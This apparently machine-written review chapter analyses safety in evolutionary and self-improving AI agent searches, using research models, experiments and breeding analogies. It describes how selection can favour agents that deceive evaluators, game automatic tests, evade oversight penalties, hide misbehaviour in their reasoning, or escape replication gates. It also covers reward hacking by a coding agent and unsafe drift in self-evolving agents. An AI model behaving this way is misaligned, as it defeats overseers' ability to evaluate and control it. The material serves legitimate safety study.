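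Repeated checks create a problem because each check that decides which candidates reproduce gives the search another chance to adapt to it. Sheth and colleagues propose oversight systems that evolve alongside the agents. Eicher's results suggest that this will help only if the overseers also become better at recognising harm, since changing the tests alone lowered true value.

Tests reserved from selection can show whether agents have adapted to the tests used to select them, just as held-out tasks can show whether agents have adapted to the tasks used to score them. If 2% of agents fail the selection test and 9% fail an equally difficult reserved test of the same trait, the gap suggests that some agents have adapted to the selection test. The reserved test should resemble real use and be large enough to detect rare failures. If 300 randomly chosen agents all pass, the designer can be 95%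 confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%. This estimate no longer holds if the designer keeps restarting the search until the result is good. If a harmful population has a 20% chance of passing, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten harmful populations will pass.

Lineage records help designers detect gradual change. Suppose a designer rejects any robot that is more than 2% less careful with vases than its parent. After 50 generations, carefulness could still fall to 36% of its original level without the designer rejecting any robot. Comparing each robot with its earliest approved ancestor would reveal the decline. Ofria's final method also compared organisms with their ancestors, using their actual reproduction instead of their behaviour in a separate test. This was possible because Avida can measure copying directly, whereas a designer who cares about vases would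 need reliable reports of breakages from real homes.

Sheth and colleagues warn that open-ended searches are hard to reproduce, because small early differences can lead to very different outcomes. A designer should therefore store each agent's ancestors, along with the prompts, random seeds and environments that produced them. If an agent fails a new test, the designer can run that test on its ancestors to find which generation introduced the fault. If the fault persisted once it appeared, this takes about ten tests in a lineage of 1,000 generations, because each test halves the range left to search.

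## Keeping control when agents design their successors

To refuse to copy an agent that fails a test, a designer must be running the search. Agents that write their own successors take over part of running it. They already design the next agent, and in some experiments they also influence how it is graded or which agents become parents.

### What agents can already change

The Darwin Gödel Machine lets coding agents rewrite their own code, but a fixed step, written by people, uses each agent's logs to choose what to improve. This suits coding, because getting better at coding tasks also makes an agent better at editing itself, whereas getting better at writing poetry does not. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes that step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work being scored, and a meta agent, which can edit the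 whole program, including itself. The first meta agent's instruction was simply to modify any part of the code. It could see earlier agents' scores and how many rounds were left.

The researchers did not let the agents change the evaluator, the tasks, the underlying language model, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

Their main result is that meta agents evolved on some tasks could also improve agents on a new one. They first ran the search on predicting which papers a conference had accepted and on designing rewards for a simulated robot. They then froze the evolved meta agents and gave each one 50 rounds to build an agent that could grade olympiad mathematics. The median score rose from zero to 0.63 with the evolved meta agents and stayed at zero with the original one. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave a gain of 0.62, and transferring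 only the evolved task agent gave 0.10. Part of the gain came from learning to answer in the required format, which the starting agents could not do.

The evolved meta agents wrote themselves tools for tracking scores and storing notes. In one note, an agent recorded that generation 66 was accepting 94% of papers and blamed an overcorrection in generation 65. Later generations read these notes, so an inspector who looks only at the code will miss some of what agents inherit.

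In a smaller experiment, the newest agent also chose the parents. The agents started with random choice and soon wrote rules that favoured high scorers but gave extra chances to agents with few children. The resulting test score was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for random choice and 0.53 for the researchers' rule. These differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment gives designers no performance reason to let agents choose the parents.

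Zhang and colleagues ran the agents' code in isolated containers with no general network access and with limits on time, memory and computation. They kept the test tasks hidden, logged every change and supervised the experiments. They accept that hidden tests do not stop agents from gaming the training tasks, and that these safeguards may become strained as such systems grow more capable.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let the evaluators evolve as well. The name refers to a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. The search works like this:

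1. It runs in stretches called epochs. One evaluator, such as a reviewer of papers, grades all the agents in an epoch and cannot change during it.
2. Meanwhile the search evolves rival evaluators and scores them on fixed examples with known answers, such as real acceptance decisions or human grades.
3. At the end of the epoch, the best rival takes over if it beats the current evaluator on those examples.
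4. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, so that agents don't keep credit for having pleased it.

If every estimated score is within two points of the true score, a new evaluator can be at most four points worse than the one it replaces. The known answers and the program that runs the search stay fixed.

On a coding benchmark, the best agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar search with fixed evaluators. Paper writing has no answer key, so Iacob and colleagues used a panel of four AI reviewers, whose average acceptance rate rose from 21.8% to 40.5%. But individual reviewers accepted from 5% to 86% of the best writer's papers, so the average depends heavily on which reviewers are on the panel.

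The search could also correct a bias in its evaluators. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. In the Red Queen search, the researchers collected AI-written papers that an earlier, since-replaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted roughly 30% of each kind and agreed with 80% of the known decisions. However, this reward counts every rejection as correct, even when the paper is good.

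Sharing code between agents and evaluators is another weakness. In the coding run, 83% of accepted edits changed code that the coder and its reviewer both used. Sharing helps the search because one edit can improve both, but it could also give them the same blind spots. The fixed examples are the main protection against this, but they cover only faults that their human labellers could recognise.

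| What changes | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's code | Agents edit it | Agents edit it | Agents edit it |
| How agents decide what to improve | Fixed step | Agents edit it | Agents edit it |
| The evaluator | Fixed | Fixed | Agents propose, fixed examples decide |
| How the search picks parents | Fixed rule | Fixed rule, except in one experiment | Fixed rule |

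### A tree of designs

The Red Queen search picks parents by the combined success rate of an agent and all its descendants, because an agent's own score poorly predicts how well its descendants will do. Harris develops this idea into a theory of what happens when people control which programs get computing resources but not what those programs design.

In the model, possible designs form a tree that starts from one program and never returns to an earlier design. People set f_m, the amount of computation they give to the successors of program m. They don't set Q_nm, the probability that program m designs program n. If y_m(t) is the amount of program m running in generation t, then

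y_n(t + 1) = Σ_m Q_nm f_m y_m(t).

Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. After one generation, A has three times as many descendants as B. After eight generations, B has about 3.6 (1.2⁷) to A's 3, and its lead keeps growing.

Harris measures this long-run success with the lineage exponent,

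g_n = lim Z_n(s)^(1/s),

where Z_n(s) is the amount of program n's descendants after s generations, starting from one unit of n. It is the average growth factor per generation in the long run, so it is 1 for A and 1.2 for B. A descendant's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because everything that comes from the descendant also comes from the ancestor. If every program has an exponent, then any branch whose exponent falls below that of the first program shrinks to a negligible share of the population. But the exponent depends on designs that don't exist yet, so a designer can only estimate it from the descendants so far.

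Fitness can still fall from one generation to the next, but Harris shows that a condition called η-locking rules out a lasting decline. Under this condition, every program has a probability of at least η of designing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and designs only more copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest value that any chain of designs can reach or approach.

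To see why, let η be 0.1 and the highest reachable fitness be 2, and draw a line at a fitness of 1.9. Programs below the line multiply by at most 1.9 per generation. Unlocked programs above it can double, but at least a tenth of their offspring are locked copies, so the unlocked ones multiply by at most 1.8. Locked copies of a program with a fitness of 1.95 multiply by 1.95 every generation, so they eventually outnumber everything below the line and everything unlocked above it. The same argument works for any line closer to 2. But the process can be slow, since with growth factors of 1.95 and 1.9, the ratio between the two groups takes about 270 generations to change a thousandfold.

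A designer could meet this condition by keeping a locked copy of every agent and letting the copies reproduce. In a real search, this would also help preserve agents that have passed inspection. But the locked copies take over, so the share of agents still producing new designs shrinks towards zero. A designer who wants the search to remain open-ended would have to reserve some computation for unlocked agents and accept the risk they bring.

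### Capability and deception

High fitness is only useful if the fitness function rewards what people want. Harris considers agents whose fitness is the sum of two parts,

f = f_C + f_D,

where f_C comes from real capability and f_D from deceiving the people who evaluate them. The two parts are inherited independently. With η-locking and a limit on fitness, the population's averages of both parts converge to their highest reachable values. If capability can contribute up to 1.5 and deception up to 0.1, the highest possible fitness is 1.6, and an agent reaches it only by having the most of both.

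The model therefore predicts that selection will favour deception even when the reward for it is small. But the model leaves out drift, which can outweigh such a small advantage in a small population. The prediction also depends on deception not lowering an agent's fitness in other ways. If deceiving people took computation away from the task, the fittest agents might deceive less than they could.

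A population with a high average can also include a few dangerous agents. If one in a million agents is catastrophic and ten million are running, ten are catastrophic. Harris shows that the expected benefit to people converges to the benefit expected from an agent of maximum fitness, if expected benefit is a continuous function of fitness. This guarantee fails when a vanishingly small share of agents can do unlimited harm.

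Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a computational task, instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators, though Harris acknowledges that agents might still exploit the criteria.

That limitation is serious because, if f_D is the fitness an agent gains by exploiting an automatic test, the same proof shows that selection will maximise both capability and exploitation. Avida's organisms and the Darwin Gödel Machine's node 114 both passed automatic tests by exploiting them.

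Objective criteria also do nothing to make agents honest with people. To select for honesty, a designer has to measure it, which usually means relying on human judgement again.

The Red Queen search offers a compromise by scoring its evolving reviewers against fixed human decisions. Because people made those decisions before the search began, a reviewer can't influence them, although it can learn to repeat their mistakes. This protects the scoring of evaluators better than the scoring of the agents they judge, because paper-writing agents are still selected by how highly the current reviewer rates their work.

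### Natural selection or domestication

Harris assumes that people decide which agents get computing resources. Writers on AI and evolution disagree about whether that control will protect people and how long it will last.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition among companies and armies will favour AI agents that replace people, deceive others and gain power. He called agents selfish if they spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. On this view, people may have no real choice about which agents they select, since a company that rejects a ruthless but effective agent can lose to one that accepts it. Hendrycks also doubted that the mechanisms usually used to explain altruism would protect people. Kin selection would favour AI systems that help similar systems, and reciprocity works only while people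 have something to offer in return.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in *PNAS* in April 2026 about evolvable AI, meaning AI systems that can undergo evolution. They proposed gating replication so that systems can't copy themselves freely.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in *PNAS* in July that AI is domesticated, not feral. He had developed the idea with Simon Friederich in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They argued that selection by people with foresight is less Darwinian than selection in the wild, and that breeders can choose docility and obedience even in a competitive market. They agreed with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous.

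Both sides would worry about feral AI, but they disagree about how likely it is and whether people, while still in charge, can keep selecting for the traits they want.

Part of that disagreement is about how much competition limits the selectors' choices. Boudry's breeders are free to reject an aggressive animal, but competition may prevent Hendrycks's companies from rejecting an aggressive agent. Which description fits depends on the market and the law. A rule that binds every developer makes it easier for each of them to reject a profitable but dangerous agent.

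The comparison with breeding also holds only if people can see the traits that matter. A breeder can tell whether a dog bites, but an agent that deceives its evaluators may look docile. Even domesticated animals can acquire harmful traits that breeders don't measure, as the commercial hens did in Muir's shared cages.

Boudry's description fits most current systems, including Hyperagents, where people choose the tasks and can stop the search. It fits less well as agents take over more of the choices, which happened when the newest agent picked the parents.

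### What a gate on replication would need to do

A gate on replication is a way to keep AI domesticated, so Boudry's argument also supports having one. In Harris's terms, the gate keeps humans in control of f. People would still need good tests to decide which agents should be copied.

Escaped lineages die out if R, the average number of further copies that each unauthorised copy makes before someone shuts it down, is below 1, so a gate doesn't have to block every unauthorised copy. If R is 0.8, for example, each escape leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 unauthorised copies in total, including the first.

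But those copies can change. If each has a 1% chance of a change that raises R above 1, about one escape in 20 will produce such a copy. After 100 escapes, at least one will almost certainly have appeared, although it could still die out by chance. A designer therefore has to keep escapes rare as well as keep R low. Agents that redesign themselves make this harder, because they can look for ways around the gate instead of relying on random mutations.

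### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask whether selection could favour helpful AI even if no one controls its replication. Their answer depends on what people give the AI in return.

Each unit of AI in the model is an instance, a fixed amount of computing power. An aligned instance uses a share c of its resources to serve people, and a self-directed instance uses everything to copy itself. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves m offspring and an aligned one leaves m(1 − c), before any reward from people. But copies of the same AI share software and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable all of them. After such a failure, each instance leaves h_A offspring through its own recovery, and another h_H if people help restore it.

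People try to help aligned instances. They help an aligned instance with probability s and, by mistake, a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. In normal generations, help gives an instance mB extra offspring.

| | Normal generation | After a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | m(1 − c + sB) | h_A + s h_H |
| Self-directed | m(1 + (1 − s)B) | h_A + (1 − s)h_H |

Let r = 2s − 1, which is 0 if people help at random and 1 if they never make a mistake. In a normal generation, an aligned instance leaves m(rB − c) more offspring than a self-directed one. It also does better after a failure if r is positive. Selection therefore favours full alignment when

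rB ≥ c.

This resembles Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of people's help in place of relatedness. If the service uses 10% of an instance's resources and people are right 80% of the time, r is 0.6 and the reward has to be at least 17% of normal output. If people are right only 55% of the time, the minimum reward rises to 100% of normal output.

Depending on people in general isn't enough to keep AI systems helpful. If helpful AI makes people richer and they then support every AI system equally, self-directed systems get the same benefit without having helped.

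Some alignment can survive even without rewards in normal times, because it works as insurance. A lineage grows by multiplication, so one disastrous generation can cancel many good ones. If people offer only restoration after failures, selection favours a lineage whose instances are aligned with probability

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r,

where p is the chance of a shared failure in each generation. If the result is below 0 or above 1, the nearest of those values applies. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is the restoration that self-directed instances get by mistake, and the third is the lineage's ability to recover without people.

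Suppose p is 2% and c is 10%. If people never make a mistake and AI can't restore itself, selection favours 20% alignment. That falls to about 15% if people are right 95% of the time, and to zero if they are right less than about 86%. Even if people are always right, alignment disappears once AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can. Restoration alone is therefore weak protection when failures are rare. Rewards for helpful behaviour in normal times matter more, but they require people to keep judging AI systems accurately.

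People may also stop judging AI systems carefully. If judging takes effort and everyone shares the benefits, people who skip it do better than those who do it. In the model, selection then removes the careful judges, and alignment disappears with them. Real societies could fund the judging through taxes or require it by law, but the model doesn't include either option.

### What penalties select for

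People can also restrict the replication of systems they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao conclude that such penalties favour real compliance only within a range of strengths. If the penalties are too weak, self-direction is still an advantage, and if they are too strong, selection can favour agents that only look compliant or that avoid control altogether.

A simple example, with numbers chosen only for illustration, shows how a stronger penalty can make things worse. Suppose evaluators are right 80% of the time, and an agent they judge to be self-directed loses a share π of its offspring. Complying costs an agent 10% of its offspring, and evading evaluation costs 25%. The average numbers of offspring are then:

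- compliant agents: 0.9(1 − 0.2π)
- openly self-directed agents: 1 − 0.8π
- agents that evade evaluation: 0.75

Compliance does best when the penalty π is between about 0.16 and 0.83. Above that range, evasion does better, because evaluators wrongly penalise a fifth of compliant agents and the penalty is severe. If evaluators are right 90% of the time, a compliant agent leaves at least 0.81 offspring on average even under the maximum penalty, so evasion never does better. A designer who wants stronger penalties needs more accurate evaluators first.

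Lo and Zhao point to an experiment in which researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but concealed it.

### When replication no longer depends on people

One of the two ways AI lineages in the model can lose their dependence on people is by investing in their own recovery, for example through backups that they control. If a unit of resources produces more recovery this way than by helping people, selection favours dropping alignment completely. The change is abrupt because a lineage does best by using whichever method gives more recovery for the same resources.

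Growth alone can have the same effect. If people can provide only a fixed total amount of restoration, each AI instance gets less as the number of instances grows. When AI can grow without human help, the share people provide eventually becomes too small to reward alignment, even if the technology hasn't changed.

Alignment established through control also fades once the control ends, unless something else continues to reward it. Suppose 99% of instances are aligned, helping people reduces an instance's offspring by 10%, and people no longer reward or restore any instances. The ratio of aligned to self-directed instances then falls by a tenth each generation, and self-directed instances become the majority after 44 generations. Lo and Zhao assume an AI generation lasts three months to a year, so this would take 11 to 44 years. During the first few years, observers could easily mistake the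 alignment for permanent.

In the model, a partly aligned AI population can still drive human numbers towards zero, because self-directed AI is assumed to harm people more as the ratio of AI to people rises. In 52% of 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures occurred, alignment reached the level people needed to survive within ten human generations. Early failures helped people by slowing the growth of AI.

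In the model, AI that can't restore itself at all can't drive people to extinction. As the human population falls, people can repair less AI, so failures reduce the AI population until people can recover. This result depends on strong simplifications, including a formula that turns AI behaviour directly into human population growth. But it suggests that, as a practical precaution, designers could reserve some step in copying or recovery for people and regularly test whether agents have learned to do it themselves.

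## Changing an agent's goals after the search, and making the change last

A designer could also let the search produce capable agents without shaping their goals, then change the goals of the best ones afterwards. Ecoffet and colleagues find some support for this plan in animal breeding. People turned wolves into dogs, and a Russian programme bred friendly foxes within a few decades.

### The farm-fox experiment

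The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in 1959. He suspected that many features of domestic animals, such as floppy ears and patchy coats, were side effects of selection for tameness, so he selected for tameness alone. He started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Trut (1999), in *Early Canid Domestication*, describes the procedure. Each month, from when a pup was one month old until it was six or seven months old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The researchers graded the foxes at sexual maturity. Foxes in the lowest class fled or bit, those in the middle class put up with handling, and those in the top class wagged their tails and whined. In the sixth generation, the researchers added an "elite" class for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people.

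The researchers did not train the foxes and kept their contact with people short, so that any change would come from inheritance. By the 1990s they typically bred no more than 4% or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. Elite foxes made up 2% of the population in the sixth generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut reports that they made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70% to 80% of the population after 30 to 35 generations.

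This speed is unsurprising given the breeder's equation. Trut's group estimated that genes explained about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes responded to an experimenter. Keeping the top 4.5% of males and 20% of females gives an average selection intensity of about 1.75, which predicts a shift of 0.35 × 1.75, or about 0.6 standard deviations, in the first generation. But the programme went through 45,000 foxes in 40 years, and it changed the population by further selection without changing any individual fox's goals. A designer copying the method would need many variants of the evolved agent and a reliable test of the trait.

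The foxes' origins also explain some of the speed. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced them to eastern Canada, where breeders on Prince Edward Island had farmed foxes since the late 19th century. The island's foxes were unusually friendly, and experts at the time associated docility with fertility. In 1928 a fur-trade promoter supplied 65 pairs to start a Russian industry. The mitochondrial DNA of all 24 foxes sampled from the experiment matched Canadian types. *Missing history of a modern domesticate* (2024), which Trut co-wrote, also places the first captive breeding in Atlantic Canada, in 1896.

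Belyaev's selection therefore probably made existing variants more common rather than depending on new mutations. When he tried the same with wild river otters, few bred in captivity and he gave up. Before relying on later selection, a designer should check that at least some of the evolved agents already show the desired disposition.

Neither side denies that the foxes became tamer, and the rest of the dispute is about the side effects. Lord and colleagues argue that most of these predated the experiment and that chance could explain their spread in such a small population. Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepted some of the points about the foxes' origins but called the criteria for a domestication trait too restrictive. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, replied that tameness is the only trait all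 domesticated animals share, and that they share it by definition.

### What tameness shows about goals

Much of the change may be a loss of fear. Ordinary fox pups start to show fear of unfamiliar things at six weeks, while the selected pups start at nine weeks or later. After 12 generations, the selected foxes' resting level of stress hormones was just over half that of a control group, and it halved again by generations 28 to 30.

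An animal can lose its fear of people and keep the rest of its goals. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* reports that domestication usually changes how easily something triggers a behaviour, but not the motivation behind it. When researchers bred red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, to be less afraid of humans, the birds became calmer but were just as motivated to perch and dust-bathe.

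The elite foxes did acquire something new: they sought people out, and those that escaped from the farm all came back. But a fox that wants a person's attention doesn't necessarily share that person's goals. When tested in groups, pups snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for the handler's favour. The experimenters had selected foxes for how they treated people, not each other. A designer who selects evolved agents for friendliness to users might similarly get agents that compete for approval but whose other goals are unchanged.

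### Killer bees

The same plan can fail when animals breed freely. The Brazilian government asked the geneticist Warwick Kerr for a bee that would make more honey in the tropics. In 1956 he brought 36 African queens to a research station in the state of São Paulo and crossed them with European drones. Screens called queen excluders kept the queens inside the hives. According to *Engaging indigenous and academic knowledge on bees in the Amazon*, a local beekeeper removed the screens in October 1957, and 26 queens escaped with small swarms.

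The Africanised bees had the traits they were bred for. *Managed European-Derived Honey Bee, Apis mellifera sspp, Colonies Reduce African-Matriline Honey Bee* says that in the American tropics they survive better than European bees and produce more honey. They are also much more defensive, so beekeepers had to move their hives to remote places. The bees had reached Mexico by 1986, and *Reexamination of honey bee Africanization in Mexico and other regions* says they now range from northern Argentina to the central and southern United States.

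Trut's group decided which foxes mated, so it could keep correcting them for decades. Once the queen bees had escaped, breeding gentler bees at the station would have done little about the swarms outside. Reshaping agents after a search therefore depends on preventing them from replicating on their own until the reshaping is finished. Ecoffet and colleagues cite the bees as a reason for humility, along with the cane toads released in Australia, which caused great ecological damage and did nothing about the problem they were supposed to solve.

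### Fine-tuning an evolved agent

Gradient training could change an individual agent without breeding from it. This requires adjustable weights and a loss with a usable gradient. A designer can fine-tune an evolved neural controller, or the language model inside a coding agent. Program code and if-then rules have no gradient, so someone has to edit them, ask a language model to rewrite them, or go back to selection. Many evolved agents combine trainable weights with code or text. If a designer fine-tuned only the language model inside a hyperagent, the agent would keep its evolved tools and inherited notes, and a bad habit could survive in either.

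Even in a network, the gradient corrects only errors that show up in the training data, so fine-tuning on pale floors would not turn a speck-seeking robot into a dirt-seeking one. The designer still has to find the situations that expose the wrong goal, but can now study one finished agent at length.

Fine-tuning can also miss the part of the agent that holds the goal. Suppose a robot has an inner reward that rises with the weight of its dust bag, and the designer trains its controller to leave sugar bowls alone. If the robot keeps learning, it may empty a bowl by accident, earn a large inner reward and relearn the habit. The designer would need to change the inner reward as well.

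Earlier goals can also outlast later training, as they did in Brown and Young's maze networks. But evolved networks may be easier to edit than trained ones. In one evolved network that draws a skull, changing a single weight opened the mouth. An agent's goal would be easier to change if it also depended on so few weights, but so far the evidence comes only from networks that draw pictures.

### Why a lineage keeps some copies that follow the rules

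Later training or selection may undo a designer's change to the agent. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this with an agent that must repeatedly choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In the paper's example, the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%. In each generation, all copies of the agent face the same outcome. Those that chose the rewarded action each leave m copies, and the others leave none.

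A copy that always chooses the task succeeds 80% of the time, which is the best any single copy can do. But if every copy does this, the whole lineage disappears the first time the environment rewards conduct. If a share f of the copies chooses the task, the lineage grows by a factor of mf in a task generation and m(1 − f) in a conduct generation. Its long-run growth rate is the average logarithm,

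log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f),

whose slope, 0.8/f − 0.2/(1 − f), is zero at f = 0.8. The table shows the results for m = 2.

| Share of copies choosing the task | Chance that a given copy succeeds | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | × 1.00 |
| 80% | 68% | × 1.21 |
| 90% | 74% | × 1.16 |
| 100% | 80% | Extinct after five generations on average |

This is the same matching rule as in Lo and Zhao's model of adaptation. It depends on all the copies facing the same outcome. If each copy's outcome were independent, always choosing the task would be best for the lineage too. If people never reward breaking a rule in some situation, the best share of copies that break it is zero.

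Many tests and training environments check only whether the agent completed its task. Brennan and colleagues call such an environment a sandbox. Completing the task in a sandbox always earns the reward, so selection favours agents that always choose the task, even when people would object.

One remedy is to give the agent a second objective with a fixed weight. In the paper's version, the agent chooses the task with probability

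1/(1 + e^(−(θ_T u_T − θ_C u_C))),

where u_T and u_C are the stakes for the task and for conduct, and θ_T and θ_C are the weights. Such an agent has a price. In the paper's main illustration, with the best available weights and conduct stakes of 2.5, it breaks the rule more often than not once the task stakes exceed 3.4, although people never reward that. Making the task count for nothing removes the price, but then the agent neglects tasks that people want done.

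### Socialization and how it comes undone

The alternative is for the agent to learn from experience what people reward in each kind of situation, which Brennan and colleagues call socialization. Their simplest learner just counts. After n exposures to a situation, k of which rewarded the task, it chooses the task with probability

(1 + k)/(2 + n).

With enough experience this approaches the frequency with which people reward the task, and the size of the stakes has no effect on it.

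Suppose the learner has met a situation 1,000 times and people rewarded it for following the rule every time. Its chance of breaking the rule is then 1/1,002. If it moves to a sandbox and meets the situation n more times, the chance becomes (1 + n)/(1,002 + n), which reaches one half at n = 1,000. If it had met the situation 10,000 times before the move, reaching one half would take 10,000 more encounters in the sandbox.

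Violations start much earlier. After H conduct exposures, the learner breaks the rule at its jth sandbox exposure with a probability of about j/H. Over n exposures these probabilities add up to about n²/(2H), so the chance of no violation is about e^(−n²/(2H)), which falls to one half when n is about 1.18√H. The table counts one monitored decision per exposure.

| Conduct exposures before the sandbox | Sandbox exposures until the agent breaks the rule half the time | Sandbox exposures until a first violation is likely |
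|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Any number, with limited memory | At most 7 | At most 5 |

The learner in the last row moves 10% of the way towards each new outcome, so it gradually forgets old ones. After seven sandbox exposures, it breaks the rule with a probability of at least 1 − 0.9⁷ = 52%, no matter how long it was socialized beforehand. Running many copies also makes the first violation happen sooner. With 100 copies and 1,000 conduct exposures, the first violation is likely by the fourth sandbox exposure instead of the 37th.

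When designers search in a sandbox first and reshape the agent's goals later, the agent's memory of the sandbox makes the reshaping harder. If the counting learner has earned 1,000 task rewards in situations where people want the rule followed, it needs about 1,000 contrary experiences to bring its violation rate down to 50%, and about 99,000 to bring it down to 1%. The forgetful learner would need only 44 to reach 1%, but seven exposures to a later sandbox could reverse the change.

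Adding a few conduct examples to later training doesn't solve this. If later training rewards conduct 10% of the times the counting learner meets a situation, its violation rate there still drifts towards 90%. The designer has to grade conduct correctly every time the conflict arises, leave such conflicts out of task training, or stop the sandbox from changing the agent.

### Experiments on small networks

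Brennan and colleagues tried the same sequence on small neural networks. Each network received two numbers, the task stakes and the conduct stakes, and gave a probability of choosing the task. There were 144 situations, and in 60 of them people never rewarded choosing the task. After 20,000 generations of human rewards (about 139 exposures per situation), the networks spent 3,000 generations in a sandbox (about 21 per situation).

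Networks that learned to predict which action people would reward resisted the sandbox if their training kept replaying their whole history. Their probability of breaking the rule in the 60 situations ended at 0.12, close to the counting learner's 0.13. Without replay, the probability rose above 0.99 after 3.5 exposures per situation.

Reversing the order confirmed that memory preserves bad habits too. After 2,000 generations in a sandbox and 20,000 with human rewards, the network with full replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time. The network without replay was breaking it less than 10% of the time within about 30 generations.

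Other networks used reinforcement learning to repeat their own rewarded actions. After socialization, they always followed the rule at stakes they had trained on. When the researchers doubled the largest task stakes from training, these networks broke the rule with a probability of 0.83 without replay and 0.69 with it. Two networks that predicted the rewarded action from the stakes alone stayed below 0.1. A third, which also received a marker for the situations where people never rewarded the task, reached 0.43. A designer should therefore test a reshaped agent at higher stakes than it has faced before.

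These networks are far simpler than language models. Brennan and colleagues propose a similar experiment on an open-weight language model but have not run it.

### When a fixed prohibition is better

The counting learner's probability of breaking a rule never reaches zero, so it never stops altogether. A designer can make it more cautious by starting it with imaginary experience, such as 10,000 occasions on which people rewarded conduct. A prohibition is the extreme case, because no experience can make the agent choose the forbidden action. The table compares the two over 139 exposures, first if the designer is right that people never reward breaking the rule, and then if they reward it 5% of the time.

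| What the agent starts with | Expected violations if the designer is right | Chance that a deployment of 100 copies survives if the designer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 imaginary conduct reward | 4.5 | 92% |
| 10,000 imaginary conduct rewards | 0.014 | 0.1% |
| A prohibition | 0 | 0.1% |

Brennan and colleagues conclude that a designer who is sure that people never reward an action should prohibit it. If unsure, the designer should let the agent learn whether people reward it, starting from a belief as strong as the designer's confidence. When one violation can end a whole deployment, only a prohibition rules out that outcome, but a mistaken prohibition can also be fatal.

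The last column probably overstates the danger of a mistaken prohibition. It assumes that a copy that refuses a rewarded task leaves no offspring, whereas a real product that wrongly refuses a request might lose only a customer. In an extension of the model where such copies keep some of their offspring, always following the rule can be the best policy even if people occasionally reward breaking it. A designer who controls copying can also correct a mistaken prohibition in the next version.

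A prohibition in this sense has to make the action unavailable to the agent, for example by denying it permission. A written instruction to refuse is not enough, because the agent may ignore it. Making an action unavailable is practical for deleting files or sending money, but much harder for a broad fault such as dishonesty.

The model also assumes that the learner correctly identifies which action people rewarded and can't influence their judgement. Through socialization, an agent learns whatever its environment rewards, so it would learn careless conduct from careless users.

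### Agents that keep changing in use

Many language-model agents now store memories, write themselves tools or update their weights while they work. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) reviews this field, drawing on a pool of 683 papers. It describes how an agent produces possible updates from its experience and keeps the ones that seem useful. This is selection inside a single agent. An update that helps with one task may be unsafe elsewhere, so repeatedly selecting for usefulness can cause drift even if nobody attacks the agent.

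Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to skip the confirmation step for one urgent order. The instruction isn't malicious, and it is harmless if the agent applies it only to that order. But if the agent saves it as a memory, it may skip confirmation for the same user next week, and if it turns the memory into a standing procedure, it may skip confirmation for every user.

Researchers have already found some evidence of this kind of drift. Chen and colleagues cite work in which experience from harmless tasks made web agents and embodied agents less safe. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) credits Shao and colleagues with the first empirical evidence of "misevolution", in which agents develop unsafe behaviour as they accumulate experience without guidance. It also cites research on an "alignment tipping process", in which small disturbances compound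 until an agent is badly misaligned. Tipping would be worse than the counting learner's steady decline, because a designer could not extrapolate from early measurements.

Lin and colleagues mostly studied attacks. In Hermes, an open-source agent framework built around self-evolution, all 40 of their attack payloads persisted through the agent's own updates. Attacks and drift during ordinary work need separate tests, because an agent that resists one may still be vulnerable to the other.

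Chen and colleagues ask for evaluations that follow an agent over time, because stopping one bad action doesn't remove the memory or procedure that caused it. They found little evidence on whether repairs reach everything derived from a bad update, or whether they last once the agent starts adapting again.

To measure drift, a designer could give an agent a long run of ordinary tasks with no attacker, save copies along the way, and put every copy through the same reserved tests with learning switched off. Each copy needs many trials. In the counting model, an agent with 1,000 conduct exposures has only a 3.7% chance of breaking the rule after 37 sandbox exposures, so it would pass 20 trials without a violation almost half the time. The designer needs roughly 770 trials per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in violations from 1% to 3%. After a repair, the designer should let the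 agent resume learning and then run the tests again.
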